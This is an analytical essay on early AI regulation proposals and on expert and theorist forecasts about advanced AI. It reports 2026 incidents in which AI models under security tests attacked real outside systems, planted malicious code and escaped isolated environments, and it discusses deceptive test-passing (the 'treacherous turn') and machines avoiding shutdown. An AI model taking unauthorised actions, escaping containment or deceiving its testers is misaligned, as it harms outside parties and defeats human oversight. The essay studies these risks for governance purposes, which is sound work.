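Courts took up the claims against Tesla and Character.AI only after people had died. A judge can make a company pay for such harm but cannot examine its product before it goes on sale. Between 2014 and 2019, several writers designed institutions that could step in earlier. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a small body of experts to advise the government on robots. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Justice Department, proposed an agency that could keep dangerous programs off the market. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto wanted private companies to regulate AI under government licence. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in private practice, wanted to make companies harder to sue if they let a public agency check their systems. Scherer's scheme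 gives the most detail on who pays after a harm, and events in 2026 tested parts of it.

### Scherer's certification scheme

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed dividing AI regulation among three institutions according to what each does well. Legislators have democratic authority but little technical knowledge, so they would set the goals. An agency can hire specialists, so it would judge whether a system is safe. Courts are good at establishing the facts of one accident, but they see a technology only through the cases lawyers find worth bringing and the expert witnesses each side picks, so they would decide only who pays. Scherer posted a first draft in May 2015, a year before Delvaux presented her draft to the European Parliament's committee.

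The scheme has five steps:

1. Congress passes an Artificial Intelligence Development Act. Its purpose is to make AI safe and secure, to keep it under human control and to align it with people's interests.
2. The Act creates an agency with a board of governors. The board defines AI, subject to Congress's approval, and publishes the standards for certification, such as the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals and the means of human control.
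3. A developer tests its system under the agency's rules. It then submits the results with the complete source code and a description of the hardware and software it used.
4. The agency's staff run their own tests. They may certify the system for general use or only for certain settings.
5. The developer may sell the system with or without a certificate, but the choice determines how easily a victim can sue.

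If the system is certified, the victim has to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If it is not certified, liability is strict. It is also joint and several, so the victim can collect the whole sum from any one company that developed, distributed, sold or operated the system, and that company must then pursue the others for their shares. Scherer chose this arrangement over a power to ban products because he thought a ban would stifle innovation. He accepted that compulsory approval, like that for medicines, might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

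Human control and alignment were unusual aims for a draft statute in 2016. Scherer took them from AI researchers, along with a leading textbook's example of a machine that is told to minimise human suffering and calculates that it should end the human race. He thus identified loss of control, one of the problems that today's frontier laws address. He was also partly right about the mechanism, since he expected more versatile systems to behave in ways their designers had not foreseen. But he attributed much of this to what a system learns after it is sold, whereas most of a language model's abilities come from training before release.

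The third step also fits ordinary software better than a language model. A language model runs on fairly short code, and its behaviour depends on billions of parameters. Scherer's list of documents doesn't mention parameters, although it ends with a general demand for any other information relevant to safety.

### A frontier model under the scheme

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model in 2026. A start-up uses the model to build an agent that runs pumping stations, and a water company buys the agent. The agent opens the wrong valves and floods a warehouse, causing $10 million of damage. The developer and the water company are rich, but the start-up has only $2 million. If the court has to divide responsibility among all three, it assigns 20 per cent to the developer, 50 per cent to the start-up and 30 per cent to the water company.

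| Status of the system | What the warehouse owner must prove | Who bears the $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, and nobody was careless | Negligence, so the claim fails | Owner, all of it |
| Certified, and only the start-up was careless | The start-up's negligence | Start-up $2 million, owner $8 million |
| Uncertified | That the system caused the flood | Developer $5 million, water company $3 million, start-up $2 million |
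| Certified, but the start-up then altered it | That the altered system caused the flood | Water company $8 million, start-up $2 million |

In the uncertified case, the owner would probably sue the developer for the full $10 million. The developer could then recover $3 million from the water company and the start-up's last $2 million, so it would pay most of the start-up's share as well as its own. This gives the developer a strong reason to seek a certificate, because without one it is liable for the products of customers it may hardly know.

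The second row shows a gap in the public fund Scherer proposed for victims who win a negligence case but cannot collect. The fund would pay only if all the private companies involved in developing or operating the system were insolvent. Here two of them are solvent, although neither did anything wrong, so on a literal reading the fund would pay nothing.

The case in the last row would cause disputes most often. Under the scheme, a judge holds a hearing before the trial to decide whether the system still matched the certified version and, if not, who changed it. Companies involved before the change keep their protection, and those involved after it face strict liability. Scherer also suggested that a developer should lose its protection if it sells to a distributor without a licence that forbids modification. This makes sense for a robot or a driverless car, but the developer of a general-purpose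 model earns money by letting other companies adapt it, so it would have to choose between its protection and much of its business.

### Closed tests and the incidents of 2026

A company has to test a system before anyone can certify it, and the test may be dangerous. Scherer therefore wanted testing done in a closed environment. His suggested rules would forbid tests on networked computers, on robots or machines that can handle physical objects, and on systems above a certain level of computing power. A developer that followed the rules would be exempt from strict liability for any harm during the test.

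Ten years later, AI models under test did reach the outside world through a network. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reported four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models were doing security exercises, built by an outside partner, in which each had to find secret information on a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, the model put harmful software in a public library of code, and 15 outside systems installed it.

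When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. Its researchers reran the worst incident from partway through, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

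Anthropic also believed that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This only partly supports Scherer's rule against networked computers, because Anthropic thought it was already following such a rule. His scheme would have added a penalty. A misconfigured test would have broken the agency's rules and made the developer strictly liable for the damage, giving it a good reason to check the connection beforehand. An agency could hardly have done all the checking itself. Anthropic found the fourth case only because it noticed that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

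Scherer's approach handles two further cases less well. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A developer can obey a rule on isolation and still lose control of its model, and under Scherer's scheme the victims would then have to prove negligence. In the second case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access during a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. Scherer's closed-environment rules would have prohibited that test if they applied to public bodies, but he wrote them for developers and did not say what precautions his proposed agency's own testers should take.

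His limit on computing power would work less well today. He meant it to keep an untested program from having much effect, but a frontier model needs powerful hardware to run at all. A developer that obeyed a low limit could test only a smaller, weaker model than the one it planned to sell. Later laws use compute thresholds in nearly the opposite way, to decide which models need more scrutiny.

### Hidden workshops and large data centres

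Scherer expected regulators to have trouble even finding AI projects. He thought development could be discreet, because it needs little visible equipment, and diffuse, because participants may live in different countries and belong to no common organisation. It could also be "discrete", meaning that people make components separately without knowing how others will combine them, and opaque, because outsiders may be unable to see how a system works. He pointed to scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning code. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes to it, and on one day that month nine people in at least four countries made 19 changes.

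He had doubts about this picture himself. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014, and other large technology firms were investing heavily. He wrote that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years.

That second forecast was more accurate. Training frontier models is not discreet, and it is mostly not diffuse. In 2024 Meta used up to 16,000 specialised chips to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using only about 2,000 for a model it released that December, but that is still far more than anyone could run in a dorm room, one of the places where Scherer imagined people contributing to AI projects. A regulator can easily find the eight companies whose frontier models Bommasani and colleagues named, and the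 data centres are easy for the voters who campaign against them to locate.

Some developers, however, including Meta and DeepSeek, publish a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. People can then run and alter such an **open-weight model** on their own or rented machines, in any country, without telling anyone. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A regulator would learn little about altered copies like this one from a certificate for the original model. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so a regulator that wants to influence an open-weight model has to act before its release. Scherer's premise is thus mostly wrong about how companies train frontier models but right about what can happen to open-weight models afterwards.

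Development is still discrete in Scherer's sense, as companies rely on free software libraries, other people's text and other firms' chips. It is also opaque. Scherer attributed this mainly to trade secrets and complicated interactions between components, but the main reason now is that even a large language model's developer, who can inspect every parameter, cannot fully explain its answers, and publishing the code would not solve this.

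In a commentary for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, the legal philosopher John Danaher wrote that diffuseness and opacity were probably the most serious of the four difficulties Scherer raised. He agreed that existing institutions could regulate large corporations more easily than scattered programmers, but warned that large corporations have considerable lobbying power.

### An adviser or a gatekeeper

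Calo proposed a much smaller role for the government. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Brookings, 2014) begins with drivers who said their Toyotas had accelerated on their own. The federal road safety agency lacked the expertise to examine the software, so it asked NASA, which found no electronic fault. Calo thought this was a poor way to make policy in the long term. His commission would employ a handful of engineers and lawyers to fund research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, and submit expert briefs to courts. It would have no enforcement powers, at least at first, because he considered a general enforcement regime highly undesirable so early in the technology's life. But he wanted the core of an agency in place in case it later had to regulate.

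Calo distinguished robots from other computers because robots are "software that can touch you". American courts treat a physical injury very differently from a lost document, so the distinction had a legal basis. But it would have excluded most of what a chatbot does. Calo did not apply it strictly, since his examples included programs that trade shares.

In Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, Ronald Bailey objected that advisory bodies tend to seek larger budgets and more power. He feared that Calo's commission would do to robotics what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done to nuclear power. The nearest thing to it today is CAISI, the American testing centre, which still depends on voluntary agreements with developers. This is weak evidence against Bailey's prediction, because CAISI is only a few years old.

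In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Tutt disagreed with Calo and argued for regulating algorithms rather than robots. He argued that one agency should cover them because the same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane. He also noted that others could copy an algorithm and use it in ways its author had never imagined. Of the proposals made before 2019, his comes closest to treating a general-purpose model as the thing to regulate.

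Tutt modeled his proposed agency on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. The agency could set standards, require disclosure or, for the most dangerous algorithms, forbid sale without approval. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that satisfactory measures existed against harmful misuse. The proposal appeared in an American law journal five years before ChatGPT and covered both misuse and testing before release, two subjects that the early debate supposedly missed.

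The details are less suited to frontier models. Tutt's sample standard for a driverless car was fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. Even with no fatal accidents, a fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles to pass. The test has a clear meaning because a car's purpose and the rate at which people crash are both well known. A language model has no single intended use, and nobody has a comparable figure for how often models help someone make a weapon.

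### Private regulators for hire

Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) counts as a late proposal, since GPT-2 already existed. Clark and Hadfield thought public agencies would always be too slow and too poorly funded to keep up with AI. Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. They proposed giving investors and engineers a reason to work on regulation.

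In Clark and Hadfield's design, the government would first set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It would then license several private regulators, each with its own method of achieving that outcome. Every AI company would have to hire one, but could choose among them and switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would test their results and revoke the licences of those that failed. To test the regulation of drones with face recognition, for example, government officials might try to break into the drones' software themselves. Clark and Hadfield imagined that OpenAI's safety and policy team might leave to become such a regulator.

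The obvious danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A private regulator that depends on its clients' fees has a motive to be lenient. Clark and Hadfield examined two failures of this kind. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to bonds that soon became nearly worthless. In aviation, the US government had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the company's aircraft before two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. An official inquiry in 2015 had found that one government inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work across the industry, had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

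Clark and Hadfield concluded that private regulators need independence from the companies they regulate and close public supervision. They found a more hopeful example in medical devices, where five countries accept safety audits by the same approved private firms. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, although it was too early to know whether the audits worked. They also argued that a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies.

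This last argument fails for frontier models, because far fewer than a thousand companies develop them. Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that if only two or three firms developed a certain type of AI, they could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. With eight developers and four regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income. Few regulators would risk that by being strict. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of such markets, leaves open whether they would cover many AI companies or only a few that build general-purpose systems. A market could work for the thousands of businesses that build products on frontier models. Frontier developers themselves are easy to find because there are so few of them, but that also makes them a poor customer base for competing regulators.

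Outcomes are also hard to measure when the harm is rare. A private regulator whose clients have never caused a catastrophe may be excellent or just lucky. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later restatement of the proposal, still has governments set the goals and private regulators set the technical requirements. For catastrophic risks, governments would have to define those goals in terms of test results, which requires much of the technical knowledge the scheme was supposed to bring in from outside government.

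### Definitions, delay and the cost of approval

All four designs need a way to decide which systems they cover. Scherer thought this was one of the hardest problems. Experts disagreed about what AI was, and a definition based on pursuing goals could include a simple stamping machine. He settled for defining AI as machines that do things that would require intelligence in a person, and admitted that this was circular. Calo gave the example of Nevada, which in 2011 defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance would have qualified, and had to replace the law.

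Danaher replied that "energy", "medicine" and "transport" are vague too, and governments regulate all of them. He recommended putting a broad definition in the statute and letting the regulator work out what deserves attention. Scherer's agency would similarly have revised its definition from time to time. This approach works well for an agency with experts and discretion, but less well for a criminal law or a heavy fine, where a company needs to know in advance whether the rule applies to it.

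Tutt tried to avoid the problem with a scale from Type 0, a program that only follows fixed instructions, to Type 4, one that could repeatedly improve itself. Type 3, which he nicknamed "Sentient", could pass a Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it was human. But a scale based on imagined milestones can go out of date as quickly as a definition. In 2025 researchers at the University of California San Diego found that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of such tests. It would therefore have counted as Type 3, although nobody had shown that it was sentient or that it matched people at most work.

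Critics also argued that approval would slow innovation. The R Street Institute, in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, described licensing as part of an onslaught of proposed AI regulation. The AI Now Institute, which is much more sympathetic to regulation, worried that FDA-style oversight could turn into "check-box certification" and distract from enforcing existing law.

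Tutt answered mainly with the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company dissolved a medicine in a poisonous liquid without testing it, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress required the FDA to review new drugs before they were sold. In the early 1960s the FDA's delay in approving thalidomide spared the United States most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere. Tutt expected Congress to regulate AI only after a similar disaster, unless it acted first. These are strong examples, but they cover only the harm from drugs that reached patients too soon. Tutt didn't compare that harm with the deaths of people waiting for good drugs to be approved.

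Scherer proposed making certification optional, so that a company could sell its product without waiting for approval if it accepted strict liability. This causes less delay than Tutt's scheme but gives less protection against the largest harms. A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, so strict liability gives it no added reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

### What has become law

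The American frontier laws contain some of the institutions these authors wanted, but few of the powers.

| Feature | Proposed by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public body of technical experts | Calo, Scherer, Tutt | Exists as CAISI; developers take part voluntarily |
| Developers report their own safety tests | Scherer | Required by state law for large developers |
| Private examiners | Clark and Hadfield | Required in Illinois from 2027; licensed ones only in the federal draft |
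| Approval before sale | Tutt | Not adopted |
| Rules for isolating models during tests | Scherer | Not adopted |
| Liability that depends on certification | Scherer | Not adopted |
| Public fund for victims | Scherer | Not adopted |

The Illinois audits only partly resemble Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market, because companies in Illinois write their own standards, whereas under their proposal the government would set the goal. China's security assessments of public chatbots are closer to Tutt's gatekeeper. The EU's new product liability rules impose strict liability, as Scherer wanted for uncertified systems, but a certificate does not exempt a company from it.

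Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025 by California state senator Jerry McNerney, combined Scherer's bargain with private regulators. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The bill did not become law that year. Such a bargain is fair to victims only if the certification tests are good at finding danger. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as the security incidents did. An agency relying on similar tests might well have certified the same models, and the organisations those models then broke into would have had to prove negligence.

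## Expert panels and theorists on machines beyond human ability

Scherer wanted a public agency to certify that people could keep an AI system under control. When he posted his draft in 2015, the fear of losing control came mainly from a few mathematicians, philosophers and outsiders who had tried to work out what a machine smarter than its makers would do. When professional bodies asked leading AI researchers about the same prospect, most thought it remote or unlikely. Both groups made claims specific enough to check against what happened.

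### A forecast of products in 1973

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reports one of the earliest systematic polls of people working in AI. The four Californian researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and may then revise their own. They believed machines were still far from human thought, so they asked when prototypes and commercial versions of AI products would appear, what people would use them for, and whether those uses were desirable.

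*Intelligent machines are on the way* (IEEE Spectrum, 1974) gave some of the dates from a Delphi study of 41 experts. The study's initial list had 21 products, and its three rounds took each expert about five hours in total.

| Product | Expected prototype | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | About right for fingerprints; decades late for faces |
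| Factory robot that sees and handles parts | About 1980 | About right: General Motors had camera-guided robots in a foundry by the early 1980s |
| Machine that learns a new game as a person would | 1980 | Decades late: DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go in 2017 |
| Tutor close to the level of a human teacher | Early 1980s | Decades late |
| Typewriter that takes normal dictation as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | Dictation software for continuous speech went on sale in 1997 and was less accurate than a typist |

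The experts' forecasts were good for narrow tasks in controlled places such as factories, but far too optimistic wherever a machine had to understand language or adapt to something new. Firschein and his colleagues knew that people tend to overestimate near-term progress, and one critic had told them that AI researchers were like a man who climbs a tree and thinks he has solved part of the problem of reaching the moon. They also noticed that experts rated their knowledge modestly while novices inflated theirs, which made it hard to give the best-informed answers more weight.

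Researchers were more cautious about human-level machines. In a poll by the British computer scientist Donald Michie, also published in 1973, most respondents thought such machines were at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Their forecast of 2023 or later was a good one.

The Delphi organisers asked whether a designer should be free to release a self-guiding machine into streets and homes without review, and who would check a program that made judgements about people. They suggested a review board of AI researchers with legal and political advisers, which could recommend legislation, set standards and write safety guidelines for robots. Calo proposed a rather similar body 40 years later. The organisers also expected machines to offer conversation and companionship, and worried that people would then have less contact with one another.

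### The panels of 2009 and 2016

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Many of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs chose the place partly for its symbolism, but they thought the two situations were very different because the biologists had faced a sudden advance, while AI researchers were often disappointed by their own field's progress.

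The panel considered the idea of an **intelligence explosion**, in which computers design more intelligent computers, which do the same in turn. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that there was "overall skepticism" about this and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turn attention to shorter-term problems. Panel members still agreed that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

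Their near-term warnings were much more accurate. One was that malicious software able to learn and reason might study a person or an organisation for a long time through many sources of data, then secretly do something damaging. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but wanted defensive research to begin before one occurred. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used a Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The panel had foreseen the harm, but it imagined malware that could itself learn, whereas the attackers used a commercial general-purpose model.

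The panel's other warning was about machines that "appear to care and nurture" but have no feelings. The panel had in mind "virtual or robotic systems", so its warning covers a chatbot such as Character.AI's better than the European Parliament's passage on attachment to robots does, even though that passage came eight years later.

Horvitz then persuaded Stanford University to host a study that would report every five years for a century. His founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), repeated the warning about "criminal AI" and added that such AI might run experiments to improve its skills. He asked whether programs could secretly persuade people to vote differently, and whether a machine that sounds human on the telephone should have to disclose that it is a machine. He also listed loss of control as a subject for study, partly because research might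 calm people's fears by showing that it could not happen.

The first Stanford panel had 17 members, including Calo and five people who had served on the AAAI panel. Its report for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), considered a typical North American city and left out military uses. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Its members wrote that no machine had lasting goals of its own and that nobody was likely to build one soon. They expected progress to be gradual because each application took years of specialised work.

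On regulation, the panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided", because AI was not one thing and its risks differed from one field to another. Members made three recommendations:

- build up technical expertise at all levels of government;
- remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI systems;
- spend more public and private money on studying those effects.

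The second would have helped outsiders test AI products, because American computer misuse and copyright laws left it unclear whether academics and journalists could examine a company's system without its permission.

The argument against general regulation was reasonable for the systems of 2016. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, because a dangerous ability in the model can reach every product built on it. The panel discussed a similar problem with software components, which one company may write and many others use in different products. Members thought it impractical to hold every supplier to the standards of the most critical use, but unwise to leave components unregulated in such uses. They proposed no solution beyond saying that regulators would need more expertise.

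Their view of how to regulate has held up better. They cited research on privacy law that found detailed rules in France and Spain led companies to do the minimum, while broad goals, transparency and real enforcement in Germany and the United States produced better protection. California's SB 53 takes the second approach by having developers write and publish their own safety frameworks.

### Wiener, Good and the logic of self-improvement

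In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that a machine that learns can find strategies its programmer never considered. His first example was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. He warned that such a machine may also act so fast that people understand what it is doing only when it is too late to stop it. They should therefore be sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is what they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". For example, a machine trained on war games might pursue victory as the games defined it, even if its own country did not survive.

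Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine is not a genie and has no will, so it can only carry out what its program implies. That is true, but it does not answer Wiener, who had not assumed that machines have a will. A program can follow its instructions exactly and still do something nobody wanted. Wiener asked scientists to think decades ahead about the consequences of their work, but he did not propose a law.

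The British statistician I. J. Good made the argument that the AAAI panel later doubted. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn improve on itself. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

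Whether the argument works depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose it takes two years to double a machine's design ability, and a machine twice as able does the same work in half the time:

- if each doubling takes the same amount of work, the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into four years;
- if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every one takes two years, which is fast but steady growth;
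- if each takes four times as much work, the doublings take two years, four years, eight years and so on, and progress slows.

Good had no evidence about which case was realistic, and it remains the main disagreement about his argument.

Good opened by saying that human survival depended on soon building a machine that surpassed human ability, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but correctly guessed that advanced AI would use vast artificial neural circuits. According to the journalist James Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

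### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on goals, tests and races

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had co-founded an institute to study the problem, asked how a machine would acquire its goals. One of his examples in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) was a proposal to train a machine to value human happiness by showing it smiling faces. The pictures would fit the goal of producing smiles just as well as the goal of making people happy. A weak machine might behave acceptably with either goal, but a very powerful one with the wrong goal might cover everything in tiny pictures of smiling faces. Nobody would have programmed this goal, and the error would not show in training.

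Yudkowsky thought AI might go from below human level to far above it very quickly. He expected a plan that needed everyone's cooperation to fail, because a single defector could ruin it. He had more hope for a small, well-funded group solving the technical problem before anyone built a dangerous machine.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas their best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so it would not automatically be kind. He also argued that most goals would give a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve its goal.

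Bostrom argued that a machine that understands it is being tested has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to do as it likes. He called this change a **treacherous turn**. If he is right, good test results are least reliable for the most capable systems. The deception clause in SB 53's list of critical safety incidents covers a similar danger. The incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026 were different, because its models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse as a result.

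Bostrom also worried that competing developers would neglect safety. He had built a simple model of such a race with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2013. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's machine then causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.6 and its rival 0.5, each knows the other's figure, and each considers losing as bad as a catastrophe. If the leader sets *s* at 0.9, the rival can win by setting its own *s* anywhere below 0.8. The leader then has to cut its precautions in response, and both teams keep cutting until the rival has none left. The leader wins with *s* just under 0.1, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 90 per cent.

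Real companies are unlikely to hate losing that much, and the danger falls when teams are less hostile. A less obvious result of the model is that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. This is a possible drawback of laws that make developers publish information about their AI models. However, the model leaves out regulators and the public, who could use the same information to stop a careless team.

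Bostrom's remedies included collaboration between projects, more work on safety relative to capability, confinement of dangerous systems, and "tripwires" that shut a system down if it shows signs of danger. He also wanted any superintelligence to serve all of humanity. He described what each remedy might achieve and how it could fail, but did not write rules that a legislature could enact.

### The Asilomar principles and Dafoe's agenda

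In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risk, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants. Several covered the same dangers as the theorists' work. The participants agreed that developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", that systems designed to improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict controls, and that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI because experts disagreed. They also called for funded research on keeping AI beneficial and opposed an arms race in autonomous weapons.

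Thousands of people signed, including many AI researchers, so the division between researchers and theorists was less sharp by then than in 2009. The high threshold for agreement also had a drawback, because it favoured wording few people could object to. The principles contain no rule on who would judge whether a company had cut corners or what would happen to it if it had.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, tried to find out what enforceable versions would require. In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), he asks how to measure and forecast AI capabilities, how much progress depends on inputs such as computing power and talent, and how governments could verify an agreement not to race. These questions are closer to the work of an institute like CAISI than anything in Good or Yudkowsky. However, Dafoe offered them as a research programme, and the agenda contains no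 draft law.

### What 352 researchers expected

Dafoe had also helped to run a large survey whose results complicate the picture of researchers as sceptics. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents, on average, gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about every occupation rather than every task, the figure was 122 years. The questions are so similar that the gap suggests many respondents had no settled view.

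The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that such machines would prove extremely bad for humanity, for example by causing extinction. Grace and colleagues also showed some respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought it raised at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent thought work on that problem was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in the field. Nearly half wanted society to prioritise safety research more.

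The survey ended less than three months before the Stanford panel published its reassuring report. A panel writing by consensus will tend to report that a danger is not imminent, while a survey can show that many similar experts give it a one-in-twenty chance of happening eventually.

The survey also asked about 32 specific milestones, many of which are now possible to check.

| Milestone | Even chance by | First achieved |
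|---|---|---|
| Play the game Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | December 2025 |

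The verdicts up to 2023 come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. He called the essay forecast exactly right because he used the answers to only one version of the question, which gave 2023. The combined forecast was three years too late.

The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's program solved all 12 problems in the December 2025 competition, eight of them within the time allowed. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) lists the best student's score as 110 out of 120, so the program needed extra time to beat that score.

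Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, while the researchers' answers had implied about nine. He scored their forecasts using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the result, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and assigning 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, which Levermore raised to 0.21 after changing two verdicts. That is decent but not impressive. Someone who knew only that ten milestones would happen, and gave each a 31 per cent chance, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers knew roughly how much progress to expect, but were less good at predicting which areas it would come in. Levermore found that text and programming had advanced faster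 than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

A repeat of the survey in the summer of 2022 produced much less accurate predictions. According to Alexander, ChatGPT reached five of the milestones when it came out about three months later, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Respondents also predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten champions in 2019. Alexander suspects that many respondents give whatever number of years sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. If so, the 2016 answers were accurate partly by luck.

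### The sceptics' case

The 2009 panel had historical grounds for discounting another dramatic forecast. Researchers had promised too much for fifty years, and Good's machine had not appeared by the end of the twentieth century. *How We're Predicting AI* found that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were no different from those of non-experts.

They also argued that nobody knew how an advanced AI would work, so any rule or safety method might suit the wrong machine. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The theorists' record gives their argument some support. The theorists often imagined a machine that pursued one fixed goal and improved its own code. A large language model instead learns from an enormous amount of human writing and usually understands quite well what people mean by a request. Work done in 2009 on how to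 write a goal in formal logic for the machine they imagined would have been of little use to OpenAI in 2022. Yudkowsky's point about smiling faces still applies to language models, however, because a model can understand what people want without having learned to act on it.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, disputed Good's reasoning in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, so a better brain alone achieves little. Science has also needed more and more people and money just to keep making discoveries at the same rate. In terms of the doublings above, he thought the work grows at least as fast as the ability to do it. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of research at the leading companies, but this had not yet produced an explosion of the kind Good described. Limits on chips and electricity, and the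 time experiments take, could all slow the process. The question is still open because nobody has built the machine Good's argument starts from, one better than people at everything.

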